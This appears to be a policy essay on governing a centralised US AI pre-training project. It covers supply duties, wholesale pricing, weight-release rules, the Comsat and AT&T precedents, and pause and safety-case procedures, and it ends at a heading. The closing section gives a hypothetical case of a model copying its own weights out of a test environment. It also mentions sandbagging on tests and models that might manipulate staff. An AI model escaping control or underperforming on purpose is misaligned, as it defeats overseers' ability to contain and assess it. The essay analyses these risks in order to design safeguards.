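A founding statute could instead require the project to supply its pre-trained model to any company that met published standards for security, finances and monitoring for misuse. Rejected applicants would have a right to written reasons and an appeal to a court. "More than five" companies should be only a minimum, because licence holders would lobby to keep any maximum.

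If the project could choose the order in which companies received a model, it could also punish a critic by supplying it later than its competitors, even without refusing it access. A delay of a few weeks might decide who wins the largest contracts. The simplest remedy is to supply every licensed company on the same day.

There is a good case for one exception, allowing some companies early access to fix software. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post criticising the company's reporting, infers from launch partners' testimonials that they had Mythos Preview well before its announcement on 7 April 2026. These partners were using it for defence, and by June they had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, by Anthropic's count. The statute could allow such early access but forbid the recipients to build products with the model until everyone else had it.

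### Who pays

If Congress funded the Pre-Training Project each year, it could withhold the money when the project broke its rules. Funding the project from the companies' payments instead would save taxpayers money, but Congress would lose that leverage and the project would have a reason to charge more. Revenue from a levy on the companies' sales would rise with the use of AI, but the levy would also give the treasury a reason to favor growth over caution, which is Sanders and Schneier's objection to a government shareholding.

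In his Forethought note on the design of an international project, MacAskill proposes selling shares to member countries and outside investors, who would receive profits in proportion. His division of labour is almost the reverse of Davidson's. Private companies would develop the models under contract, the project would own them, and companies could commercialise the technology only after a two-thirds vote. Davidson would have the public body do the development and leave the selling to companies by default. Companies would therefore have a stronger position under Davidson's plan, provided that the project could not set its own price.

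### A pricing example

A hypothetical example shows why the price matters. Suppose customers buy Q = 100 − P units of AI services at price P. Running the model costs 20 per unit, and the companies that resell it have no costs of their own. The example leaves out the cost of pre-training for now.

A monopoly that sells directly earns (P − 20) × (100 − P). This is largest when P is 60, so it sells 40 units and earns 1,600.

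Now suppose that five companies resell the model, each choosing how much to sell based on what the others sell. Economists call this Cournot competition. Each company is large enough to affect the price, so competition lowers the price, but not all the way to cost. If the companies pay a wholesale price of w per unit, the retail price is (100 + 5w) ÷ 6. With w fixed at the running cost of 20, customers pay about 33 per unit and buy about 67 units.

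If the project can set its own wholesale price, w, it earns (w − 20) on each unit. The companies buy 5 × (100 − w) ÷ 6 units, and the project's profit is largest when w is 60. The retail price is then about 67, which is higher than the monopoly charged when it sold directly. The project adds 40 to the running cost, and the companies add nearly 7 more.

| Arrangement | Wholesale price | Retail price | Units sold | Project's earnings above running costs |
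|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly sells directly | None | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Five companies, supplied at cost | 20 | About 33 | About 67 | 0 |
| Five companies, project sets the price | 60 | About 67 | About 33 | About 1,333 |
| Five companies, price covers pre-training of 900 | About 37 | About 48 | About 52 | 900 |

Private resale therefore helps customers only if somebody regulates the wholesale price. Adding companies would not solve the problem, because even with a hundred of them, a wholesale price of 60 would keep the retail price slightly above 60.

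The last row adds back the cost of pre-training, here 900 in each period. If the project has to recover this from the companies, the lowest wholesale price that covers it is about 37, and customers pay about 48. They still do better than under a monopoly. But to set this price the regulator has to know the true cost, and most of the evidence is in the project's own accounts. A project that overspent or exaggerated its costs would get a higher price.

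Low margins could also reduce the number of companies. When the project supplies them at cost, each of the five companies earns about 178. If each also had to spend 200 on staff and monitoring for misuse, all five would lose money, and the market could support only four. One participant in the discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's note worried about an extreme case, in which competition drives prices so low that no company recovers the cost of offering a service, though he thought this unlikely. Fine-tuning should make it even less likely, because companies with different products do not compete on price alone. Still, a law that guarantees a sixth company the right to enter the market cannot ensure that more than five survive.

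Price regulation would have to come with a duty to supply, because a low wholesale price would not help a company that the project refused to serve. Anthropic, for example, charges the same for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin, so lack of permission, rather than price, keeps most customers from using Mythos 5.2. American regulators faced related problems with Comsat and AT&T, two monopolies that they confined to part of their markets.

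### Near-best models and older weights

Even a cheap and open supply would be of little use if the project supplied only weak models. Hadshar and Davidson's two rules for a runaway leader could help here. The leader must offer cheap API access to near-best models, and it must sell the weights of models with a tenth of the effective compute of its best. Under these rules, companies could use a recent model from the Pre-Training Project through an API and buy the weights of an older one.

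The weight rule sets a ratio, so the delay depends on the speed of progress. If the effective compute of the project's best model grows by a factor of g each year, it grows tenfold in 12 ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(g) months, which is how long it takes for today's best model to become available.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Delay before companies can buy the weights |
|---|---|
| Threefold | About 25 months |
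| Tenfold | 12 months |
| Thirtyfold | About 8 months |
| Hundredfold | 6 months |

If AI agents sped up research, the companies would get new weights sooner and more often, but the project's best model would still have ten times the effective compute of theirs. A shorter delay would therefore not mean a smaller gap in ability.

The market currently releases weights sooner than the tenfold rule would require. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with published weights had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The rule would allow a delay twice as long if growth is thirtyfold a year, and three times as long if it is tenfold. The four-month figure somewhat understates the market's delay, because Epoch AI could not score models that companies had kept secret.

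A delay of about 6 to 12 months would also give the operators of essential software time to fix its flaws before the project handed over the weights of a dangerous model. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and it wanted operators to fix their software before then.

The rule has gaps that drafters would need to close. Suppose the project trains three models with effective compute of 1, 11 and 100. When it finishes the largest, it has to sell any model at or below 10. The middle model is just above that limit, so the companies get only the smallest one and are behind by a factor of 100, or two years if effective compute grows tenfold each year. The statute could prevent this by also setting a maximum age, after which the project must sell a model's weights whatever its size.

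Measurement is harder to fix. Only the project's staff would know how much their latest methods had added to a model's effective compute. They could understate the gain to make the best model look smaller and keep an older one off the market. Inspectors would need access to the training records and enough skill to understand them.

The API rule depends on what counts as the project's best model. Epoch AI distinguishes two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April that Anthropic gave to its partners. If the law counted only finished models, the project could use an unfinished one internally for months while the companies' model still qualified as nearly the best. The definition should cover any version the project's staff use for real work.

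### What the project would keep

These rules don't fix the main weakness. The project would always hold the strongest model, and Davidson would let it build research agents from that model. The agents would help make the next model, which the project would use to build better agents, and the companies would receive each generation later. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a developer's internal use of AI as "upstream" of its public products, because that use determines which products will exist and when.

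Research agents also make the limit on what the project may do less clear. An agent that can write code for experiments can write other software too, and a director might call almost any use of it research. The same paper finds this ambiguity in some existing rules for companies, which exempt research without clearly separating it from the everyday operation of AI systems.

Companies already use models internally before the public can. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as apparent examples, and notes that a developer might never release some systems. Some of this early use is necessary because a developer has to try a model before selling it. In 2026, however, the gap between internal and public access grew much larger.

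Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. Six weeks later, the model's *System Card* (2026) described it as the company's most capable yet. The public could not buy it, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to make it generally available but was giving access to a group including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June.

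Anthropic's staff could meanwhile use the model for much more than finding security flaws. The company's risk report describes heavy internal use for coding, generating data and other work by agents. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite the company's statement that the model made its staff four times as productive on average. That figure is self-reported, and research need not speed up as much as staff productivity. But even a much smaller gain would matter if only one project had it year after year.

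Epoch AI, an outside group, estimated that on a set of cybersecurity tests, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. These tests cover only cybersecurity, where a developer has an unusually good reason to restrict access.

In June, Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, O'Brien reported, the administration let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI announced its limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol the same day. Officials thus controlled who could use two leading companies' models, though the government owned neither company.

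By November the companies' restrictions had become more selective. Ordinary customers could buy Fable 5.2 and lost only certain uses of its underlying model. But Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), drawing on an Axios investigation, described a larger gap between the models companies had and those they released. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that unreleased models surpassed every released system in mathematics, science and AI research. They also found these models harder to control and thought the public might never get some of them. As an example of what such systems can do, Exame reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, produced with help from a research version of Claude. The communities that maintain the proof-checking software Lean and its mathematical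 library said they had verified the proof.

Neither company had decided to withhold its whole next generation, and OpenAI released new versions of GPT-6 that same month. But the reports fit what many researchers expect. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly answered the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected a public release. One participant predicted that laboratories would keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate them. The Pre-Training Project could do the same and truthfully claim to be supplying useful models.

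A company that withholds its best model risks losing customers to a rival. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a leading index of AI ability in November. This pressure has limits, since competition did not make Anthropic sell Mythos Preview to everyone. But under Davidson's plan, nobody in the country could overtake the Pre-Training Project, so the public would depend entirely on the legal deadline for handing models over.

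Regulators could enforce that deadline only if they knew what the project was using. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how their internal models differ from their public ones, how much computing power goes to running the internal models, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Regulators could receive the sensitive details privately. With the same disclosures from the project, they could see whether its lead over the companies was growing and how much of the work its agents were doing unsupervised.

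The project should also test each model for safety before its research agents start work. If it waited until just before handing the model to the companies, the agents might already have spent months working on the model's successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may not test internal systems as thoroughly as public ones.

Even with disclosure and testing, the project would still have the power that comes from having the best model. Davidson's ban on selling would stop the project from getting rich, but a small group could still use its agents to plan a campaign or break into networks. Preventing that would require limits on who may command the agents. Congress could also ban research agents outright, which would greatly narrow the project's internal advantage but also slow progress, and a government racing China would be unlikely to accept that.

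## Comsat and AT&T: two monopolies confined to part of their market

The nearest American precedent for the Pre-Training Project is the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. From 1966 until the 1980s, a wholesale restriction allowed it to sell only to intermediary companies, not to final users. In 1956 AT&T, the telephone monopoly, accepted a line-of-business limit, a legal rule that confines an organisation to named activities. AT&T could still sell to the public, but it had to stay in regulated communications and license its existing patents without royalties.

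### How Congress created Comsat

In the summer of 1960 AT&T told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, that it planned to build a global satellite system. It already handled almost all international telephone calls from the United States. According to MacAskill and Hadshar's Forethought report on Intelsat, Washington objected because AT&T would probably have served only rich countries, where most of the traffic was, and the Kennedy administration wanted satellites to carry American influence into poorer ones. Officials disagreed about the alternative. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it expected legislation to take too long. The Justice Department wanted public ownership because it feared a monopoly, and the State Department wanted it so that it could negotiate with foreign governments itself.

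The Senate was divided as well. Robert Kerr wanted the telecommunications companies to own the system, and Estes Kefauver wanted the government to own it. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 was a compromise. Its third title, *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, authorised a for-profit company that would not be a government agency, but restricted who could own and run it.

Common carriers, companies such as AT&T that carry messages for any paying customer, could together own up to half of Comsat's voting shares. No other shareholder could own more than 10% of the shares. The carriers elected six of the fifteen directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not fill all six of the carriers' seats. AT&T also could not count its Comsat shares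 among the investments on which regulators let it earn a return from telephone customers.

The President appointed three of Comsat's fifteen directors. Through them the government could follow the company's affairs but not control the company, because the other twelve directors could always outvote them. In 1969 Congress amended the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* to change how shareholders elected those twelve, but it kept the three presidential seats.

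Comsat also had a diplomatic role. In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat to own the satellites, and Comsat became the American member. It invested the American share of the money, cast the American votes and managed the whole system. It was also the only American company that could buy capacity from Intelsat. Congress had left itself a way to end this monopoly through a section of the 1962 act that, as Vizas describes, preserved the FCC's power to authorise rival satellite systems. Senator Frank Church defended the section by arguing that nobody could yet tell how well the new company would serve the public.

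### The wholesale restriction of 1966

In the spring of 1965 several large customers, including news agencies, a television network and an airline, asked how they could buy satellite service directly from Comsat. The carriers replied that the law allowed Comsat to sell only to them and possibly to the government. The government's purchasing agency claimed a right to buy directly whenever it liked. Comsat asked to serve other customers when the carriers failed to, when a new service was in its early stages, or when the FCC found that this would serve the public interest.

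FCC (1966) decided that the law permitted direct sales but that Comsat should nearly always be a "carrier's carrier". It allowed direct sales where a customer's needs were too unusual for a standard price list, where the carriers refused a reasonable request, or where the national interest required it, as with NASA's Apollo programme. Papers in *Telecommunications Authorized Users, 1969-1972* show that officials considered closing this exception by moving the Apollo service to an ordinary carrier, but judged it essential to leave the arrangement as it was.

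The FCC's main reason was that the carriers could not get licences to run their own international satellites. If Comsat sold to the public, it would compete with companies that had to buy from it. And since nobody proposed that Comsat should handle ordinary telegrams or calls, it would compete only for the most profitable customers, the few large organisations that leased circuits full time.

In 1965 the international record carriers, which handled telegrams and telex messages, took in $20.2 million from leased circuits and made a combined operating profit of $20.3 million before tax. Leased circuits cost little to keep running, so losing that business could have wiped out most of the carriers' profit. The FCC expected them to recover the loss from their other customers. The federal government, which supplied over 70% of leased-circuit revenue, would have gained the most from direct sales.

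The FCC had recently dealt with a similar problem. AT&T had laid high-capacity cables across the Atlantic and offered circuits on them to the telegraph companies at the price it charged final customers, which left the telegraph companies no margin. A wholesale monopoly that also sells retail can ruin its competitors this way without refusing to supply them. In 1964 the FCC made AT&T share ownership of the next cable with the telegraph companies and excluded it from the new business in leased voice and data circuits.

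So the restriction protected the resellers, and it helped the public only if the resellers passed on the savings. But they had a reason not to. As the D.C. Circuit's *ITT World Communications Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1984) explains, regulators allowed these carriers to earn a return on their investments but not on their expenses. Carriers invested in cables but rented satellite circuits, so they preferred cable even though satellites were cheaper. The FCC therefore also had to require carriers to use cable and satellite circuits in roughly equal numbers and to set prices that reflected the savings from satellites.

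Companies that resold the Pre-Training Project's models could have a similar conflict of interest. A company that had bought the weights of an older model and devoted its data centres to running it might earn more by continuing to sell that model than by paying for access to the newest one. If enough companies were in this position, the public would get new models late even though the project had supplied them on time.

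The FCC also had to decide who would own the earth stations, which connected the satellites to the ground. At first it gave them to Comsat alone. From 1966 it required Comsat to own half and the carriers to own the other half. A committee made the decisions, with votes in proportion to ownership. Comsat managed the stations and could veto any proposal from the carriers. The FCC meant this to last a few years, but it was still in place in 1984. Earth stations correspond roughly to the data centres that would run a government project's models. If the project and the companies shared ownership of the data centres, the companies would have a say, but with half the votes the project could still block any change.

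### How the restriction ended

Newton Minow, the FCC's chairman in 1962, had foreseen that the restriction would lack a firm basis. He told congressional committees three times that year that the phrase "other authorized entities" in the bill would let Comsat compete with the carriers if the FCC allowed it. He asked Congress to delete the phrase and to define Comsat in the act as a supplier to carriers. Congress left the phrase in, so the 1966 restriction was an FCC policy that a later FCC could drop.

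Customers began to win direct access to Comsat in 1978. The carriers took weekly turns at transmitting television, and customers had to use whichever carrier was on duty. The Spanish International Network, an American broadcaster that bought programmes abroad, objected to this system, and the FCC let television networks buy directly from Comsat. In 1980 the FCC proposed to open the rest of the market, in a proceeding named after Aeronautical Radio, the airlines' communications company, which had argued for direct access in 1965.

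In 1982 the FCC adopted the change, which allowed Comsat to sell circuits to anyone and to offer complete services through a separate subsidiary. The FCC reasoned that cable was becoming cheap enough to compete and that the record carriers could survive the loss. In 1976 the carriers had earned returns of −3.3% to 5.6% on leased circuits and 31.7% to 58.3% on telex. The FCC was also removing other barriers. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, a December 1982 decision ended the ban that had kept AT&T out of the record carriers' market.

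Four record carriers sued, and in January 1984 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, struck the order down. The judges agreed that the FCC had the power to let Comsat into retail, but held that it should first have decided whether the carriers could buy from Intelsat directly and own earth stations independently. A satellite voice circuit still cost $13,500, against about $46,000 for a cable one. Comsat would charge carriers and final customers the same price, so a large customer would have no reason to go through a carrier.

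The FCC refused the carriers direct access to Intelsat later that year. In 1985 it again let Comsat into retail, a change that litigation had delayed by about three years. The carriers challenged both decisions, and Starr addressed them for the same court in *Western Union International, Inc* (1986), but Comsat kept its exclusive position into the late 1990s. A court can require an agency to give better reasons for dropping a rule but usually can't require it to keep the rule.

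By then Comsat's monopoly was eroding for other reasons. In 1984 President Reagan used the reserve power in the 1962 act to approve rival international satellite systems, and fibre-optic cables followed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999), a report on the bill to remove Comsat's special status, shows that one competitor, PanAmSat, had 19 satellites in its fleet, as many as Intelsat was operating. The committee argued that the old ownership limits now handicapped Comsat by restricting its access to capital. The committee also wanted Intelsat to become an ordinary company, and proposed barring it from selling directly in the United States until then.

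Comsat's chief executive testified on the bill, as did an executive from Lockheed Martin, the defence company that needed the limits removed to complete its purchase of Comsat. The committee approved an amended version unanimously. The U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* records that parts of the 1962 act lapsed on 17 March 2000, when the new law took effect. The law gave the FCC 180 days to determine whether customers had enough opportunity to buy directly from Intelsat. Lockheed Martin completed its purchase that summer, and Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

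Everyone who pressed for these changes had something to gain, but by 2000 the case for them was sound because the monopoly that justified the limits had ended. The case for the 1982 change was weaker, since the FCC relied on a forecast that cable would soon be competitive. A statute for an AI project could avoid relying on forecasts by stating the condition under which a restriction ends, for example that an independent developer has matched the project's best model for a year. Officials would then have to show that competition existed before lifting a restriction meant to substitute for it.

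### AT&T's bargain of 1956

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949, alleging that it had monopolised the market for telephone equipment. AT&T's local telephone companies bought nearly everything from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, and the department wanted a court to separate the two. Defense officials argued that breaking up the company would harm national security. The Defense Department depended on Western Electric and on AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, for military work, and Western Electric managed Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

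The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a judge turns into a binding order. In return for keeping Western Electric, AT&T agreed to limit its business to regulated communications and government work. Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that AT&T's telephone companies used. AT&T also had to license its existing patents free of charge to anyone who applied, except three large electrical companies that already had patent agreements with it. It could charge a reasonable royalty for later patents.

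Critics in Congress thought the government had settled for too little. The Defense Department's part in the case suggests that a government AI project would be hard to discipline in court, because the project would probably do more military work than AT&T ever did. But the limit on AT&T's business held for nearly three decades. It kept AT&T from going into the software business with Unix, the operating system written by researchers at Bell Labs, so AT&T licensed Unix cheaply to universities, which got the source code and developed it further.

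"Communications" became harder to define as telephone networks and computers merged. In 1980 the FCC decided that AT&T could sell data-processing services through a separate subsidiary. The Justice Department had meanwhile brought a second lawsuit, and in 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies in exchange for release from the 1956 limits.

The restrictions on the two companies took three legal forms:

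| Restriction | Legal form | In force | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comsat sells almost entirely to carriers | Agency policy | 1966 to 1985, except for television after 1978 | The FCC |
| Limits on who can own Comsat's shares | Statute | 1962 to 2000 | Congress and the President |
| AT&T stays in regulated communications | Court decree | 1956 to 1984 | The Justice Department and AT&T, with a judge's approval |

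The agency policy lasted the shortest time, as Hadshar and Davidson's argument about reversible rules would predict, though three examples are weak evidence and the technology changed at a different pace in each market. Even so, the policy survived for 12 years without a major exception beyond those the FCC had written into it. Its defenders were the record carriers, who would have lost money if it ended and could afford lawyers. Neither Comsat nor AT&T escaped its restriction by ignoring it. Both needed permission, because the FCC could reject their prices and a judge could punish a breach of the decree. An AI project that did not depend on outsiders in this way might ignore its restrictions.

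### What the free patents did

Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied the 7,820 patents that AT&T had to license under the settlement, about 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Many of the patents had nothing to do with telephones, because Bell Labs researched many fields.

Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so the economists used citations by other companies to measure how much later invention drew on AT&T's work. Because citations might have risen after 1956 anyway, they compared each AT&T patent with other companies' patents from the same year and field of technology that had been cited as often before the lawsuit. If the decree had made no difference, the two groups should have continued to be cited at similar rates.

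In the first five years, citations to the AT&T patents rose by about 17% relative to the comparison group, mostly because of young and small companies. This is a rough measure of the benefit, since a citation count misses unpatented inventions and doesn't distinguish trivial inventions from important ones. It is still much stronger evidence than the usual anecdotes about the transistor, which Bell Labs invented and had begun licensing before the decree.

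The economists found an increase only outside telecommunications. They argue that a free patent is of little use to a company that cannot sell what it makes. A new manufacturer of telephone switches could use AT&T's inventions, but AT&T's own telephone companies made up most of the market and bought from Western Electric. The decree kept AT&T out of other industries, so companies there could build on its patents without having to compete with it.

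Compulsory licensing therefore worked only where AT&T could not shut its competitors out. This supports combining the two rules in Davidson's plan, which require the project to supply its models and bar it from selling its own products. But if the project built AI products for government departments, which are among the country's largest software customers, companies could have excellent models and still be shut out of that market, as the makers of telephone switches were. The ban on selling would therefore have to cover sales to other parts of the state, with narrow exceptions. The exemption for government work in AT&T's decree is a poor model for those exceptions, and so is Comsat's national-interest exemption, unless someone outside the project decides when it applies.

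### Intelsat as a model for an AGI project

MacAskill and Hadshar chose Intelsat over more famous precedents, such as the Manhattan Project and the European physics laboratory CERN, because they expect people to use AGI mainly for commerce. Intelsat sold a commercial service and also mattered strategically. It launched its first satellite within a year of its founding and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

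Each Intelsat member's share of the votes was based on its use of the system. The founders first estimated use from international telephone traffic, which gave the United States about 60% of the votes, and they guaranteed that it would always keep more than half. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members holding 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could approve a launch after the delay even if the Europeans objected.

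MacAskill's plan ties votes to investment instead of use, but keeps the special majorities for major decisions. In the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, these decisions include choosing the company that gets the development contract and releasing a model's weights. The treaty also suggests that the AI's goals must not include loyalty to any one country or person. MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the plan as a whole. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up AI research only modestly, and that commercial incentives will lead companies to build AI that does what people intend.

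Some of Intelsat's rules would also suit a purely national project. Requiring outside consent for a short list of decisions would work as well with an independent board or a committee of Congress as with foreign governments, and it would leave managers free to run the project day to day. Intelsat also awarded contracts to members' companies only if their price and quality were competitive, and it could not charge some customers more than others for the same service. A national project could adopt both rules, and the second would stop it from charging a company more for criticizing it.

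Voting by investment would work badly in a national project, where the Treasury would probably be the largest investor. The Treasury answers to the President, so the formula would leave the President with the control that the safeguards are supposed to limit. Voting by use would favour the armed forces and the biggest technology companies. Comsat's divided board is a better starting point, because no single group could elect a majority. But the carriers on that board were also Comsat's customers, and their cables competed with its satellites. AI companies on the project's board could similarly use their seats to keep new companies out.

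For a national project, Intelsat's most interesting feature is its temporary founding agreement. The United States got favourable terms in 1964 by promising to renegotiate, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped US votes at 40% and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979. Congress could likewise give an AI project a charter that expires after a few years, so that the project's leaders would need a new law to continue. If Congress did nothing, the project would lose its powers, whereas inaction usually leaves powers in place.

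But the timing would have to differ from MacAskill's. His draft treaty lets the interim terms run for up to five years after the project develops AGI, or until 2045 if that comes first. The Europeans accepted temporary terms in 1964 because everyone expected America's technical lead to shrink and Europe's bargaining position to improve. An AGI project's lead might grow instead. If so, the other members would negotiate the permanent terms when they had the least bargaining power, and Congress would be in the same position. A charter should therefore come up for renewal frequently, and before the project develops AGI.

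### Circuits and patents cannot act

MacAskill and Hadshar discuss four differences between satellites and AGI: the size of the benefits, the military uses, the earlier role of government, and America's dependence on allies. They conclude that none of these ruins the comparison. Satellite circuits and patents also could not improve themselves or act on their own, and this fifth difference matters more for a wholesale restriction.

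Comsat earned nothing from unsold circuits, so it had a commercial interest in selling as much capacity as it could, and the restriction only determined who the buyers were. It could not use spare capacity to design a better satellite or plan a campaign against the FCC. Regulators could confine Comsat and AT&T just by watching what they sold, but that would not be enough for the Pre-Training Project, which could use an unreleased model to work on its successor.

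The evidence from AT&T has a similar limit. The decree freed a fixed stock of inventions that a competent engineer could study and build on, and other companies had years to do so before AT&T's next discoveries made the old ones obsolete. Model weights are useful immediately, but engineers can learn much less from them about how to make a better model, and the weights might become obsolete much sooner.

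## Reporting, pause powers and a board: a 2025 blueprint for the project

An AI project could do harm with a model it had never released, so somebody would have to watch the work itself and be able to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how this could work. She assumes that the US government has already centralised AGI development, and takes no position on whether it will or should. She draws on interviews with AI safety and governance experts, and on comparisons with nuclear regulation, aviation and manufacturing.

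A hypothetical case shows how the parts of her plan fit together. Halfway through the project's large training run, a junior engineer tests a saved copy of the unfinished model, and the model finds a way to copy its own weights to a computer outside the test environment.

### From a test result to a halt

Under the plan, technical teams would have to report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever effective compute had grown by a set multiple or a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities. For the multiple, Hastings-Woodhouse points to the companies' testing policies, which in 2025 used a twofold increase at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind.

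These multiples matter less than they seem to. As with the tenfold weight rule, if g is the yearly growth factor, growth by a factor of k takes 12 × log(k) ÷ log(g) months.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Months per doubling | Months per fourfold increase | Months per sixfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 7.6 | 15.1 | 19.6 |
| Tenfold | 3.6 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| Thirtyfold | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
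| Hundredfold | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.7 |

At most of these speeds, the quarterly report would come due before effective compute had doubled. Compute doubles in less than three months only if it grows more than sixteenfold a year. A project whose research agents had begun to speed up its work might reach that rate, and quarterly reports would then be too infrequent. A fourfold trigger would not require reports more often than quarterly until growth passed 256-fold a year, so OpenAI's twofold trigger is the one to copy.

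The engineer's result should not wait for either deadline, which makes the list of capabilities the most important trigger. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the list to name each capability and the tests that detect it. She found the companies' equivalents too vague. Only xAI had named its tests, and it had not decided what scores would require a response. She also wants the project to report a capability well before it becomes dangerous enough to require a pause, so that leaders have time to prepare.

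The report would go to the board, to named officials in the executive branch, and to two teams inside the project. An audit team would check whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. A risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

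Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could stop the training run without waiting for anyone to read a report. They would tell one designated colleague, who would carry out the request. Senior staff would take turns in this role and avoid contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

A saboteur could abuse this power, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges. She offers a weaker version in which staff request a pause and the audit or risk team quickly decides. The stronger version seems worth the delays. One hour-long false alarm a week would delay a 100-day training run by about 14 hours, plus the time to restart the machines.

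Toyota lets anyone on a production line stop it, and airlines train junior crew to challenge their superiors. These precedents are encouraging, but an engineer who stops a training run sets the project back in a race with China, which is far more serious than delaying some cars, and managers may hold it against the engineer.

The power to halt covers only training runs. For models already in use inside the project, the plan relies on emergency procedures that the technical team writes in advance. Research agents in daily use could do more damage than an unfinished model, so staff should have the same power to halt them.

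### Keeping training stopped

Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. In one version of the timetable, the engineer would justify the halt in writing to the audit and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the case would go to the board and a senior official a few hours later, and the board would decide whether to resume. The President could also order a halt, but only through the same designated colleague, because the data centres would have no connection to outside networks and a remote switch could not work.

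The plan is unclear about what happens when the board is split over a pause. If a longer pause needs approval, training presumably resumes when approval does not come. But Hastings-Woodhouse also says that resuming after a pause should need a supermajority of the board, which would keep training stopped until that many members agreed to restart it. If three of five board members thought the engineer was mistaken, they would have enough votes to refuse a longer pause but not enough to approve a restart.

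A statute could settle this by letting the audit team restart training in the first few hours if the engineer accepts its explanation, and by requiring a supermajority of the board to restart it if the engineer still objects. Without such a rule, managers could end most pauses before the board had heard of them.

### The safety case

Before work resumed, the technical team would have to show the board that the model was safe enough for a stated use, so the engineer would not have to prove that it was dangerous. The team would do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

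In this example, the team might argue that the model can't reliably repeat what it did, citing experts' many failed attempts to make it copy its weights again. These failures would be weak evidence on their own, because a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The team would have a better argument if it showed that the model could not escape even if it tried, for example because skilled attackers working with the model had failed to move any data out of the building.

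Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case at other times as well. The board would have to approve each of these steps by a supermajority:

- starting to pre-train a model;
- moving from pre-training to post-training;
- using the model inside the project, for research or anything else;
- giving the model access to more systems, data or computing power.

The board would have to approve internal use before any research agents started on the next model. It would also approve a plan for automated research, with limits on the authority staff could hand to AI systems and on how much those systems could speed up the work. She estimates that if research went 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. A project that didn't add reviewers would have to let most changes through unread.

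The board would also have to decide how much risk to accept. Designers of American nuclear reactors must show that they expect less than one large core meltdown in 10,000 years. An AI project could adopt a similar figure, but it would have far less experience to base its calculations on. Small risks also add up. If the project trained two models a year and the board accepted an independent 1% risk of catastrophe at each of four steps per model, the chance of at least one catastrophe during the year would be about 8%. The board would do better to set a limit for the whole year and divide it among its decisions.

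Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than those of 2025. A project that kept to her standard would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. She accepts this, but a government that had founded the project to beat China might be unwilling to pause.

She identifies one way centralising would strengthen safeguards. Companies that promise to pause at a dangerous threshold have a reason to weaken the promise when a less careful rival overtakes them, and Anthropic's policy expressly allowed for this. A single project could set one threshold without the risk of a domestic rival overtaking it. This is a good but partial reply to Hadshar and Davidson. It describes a case where competition undermines a rule instead of replacing one, but the project would still face competition from China. Anthropic's six-week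 delay to its next model in 2026 also suggests that a company with rivals can sometimes pause.

### Dissent and whistleblowing

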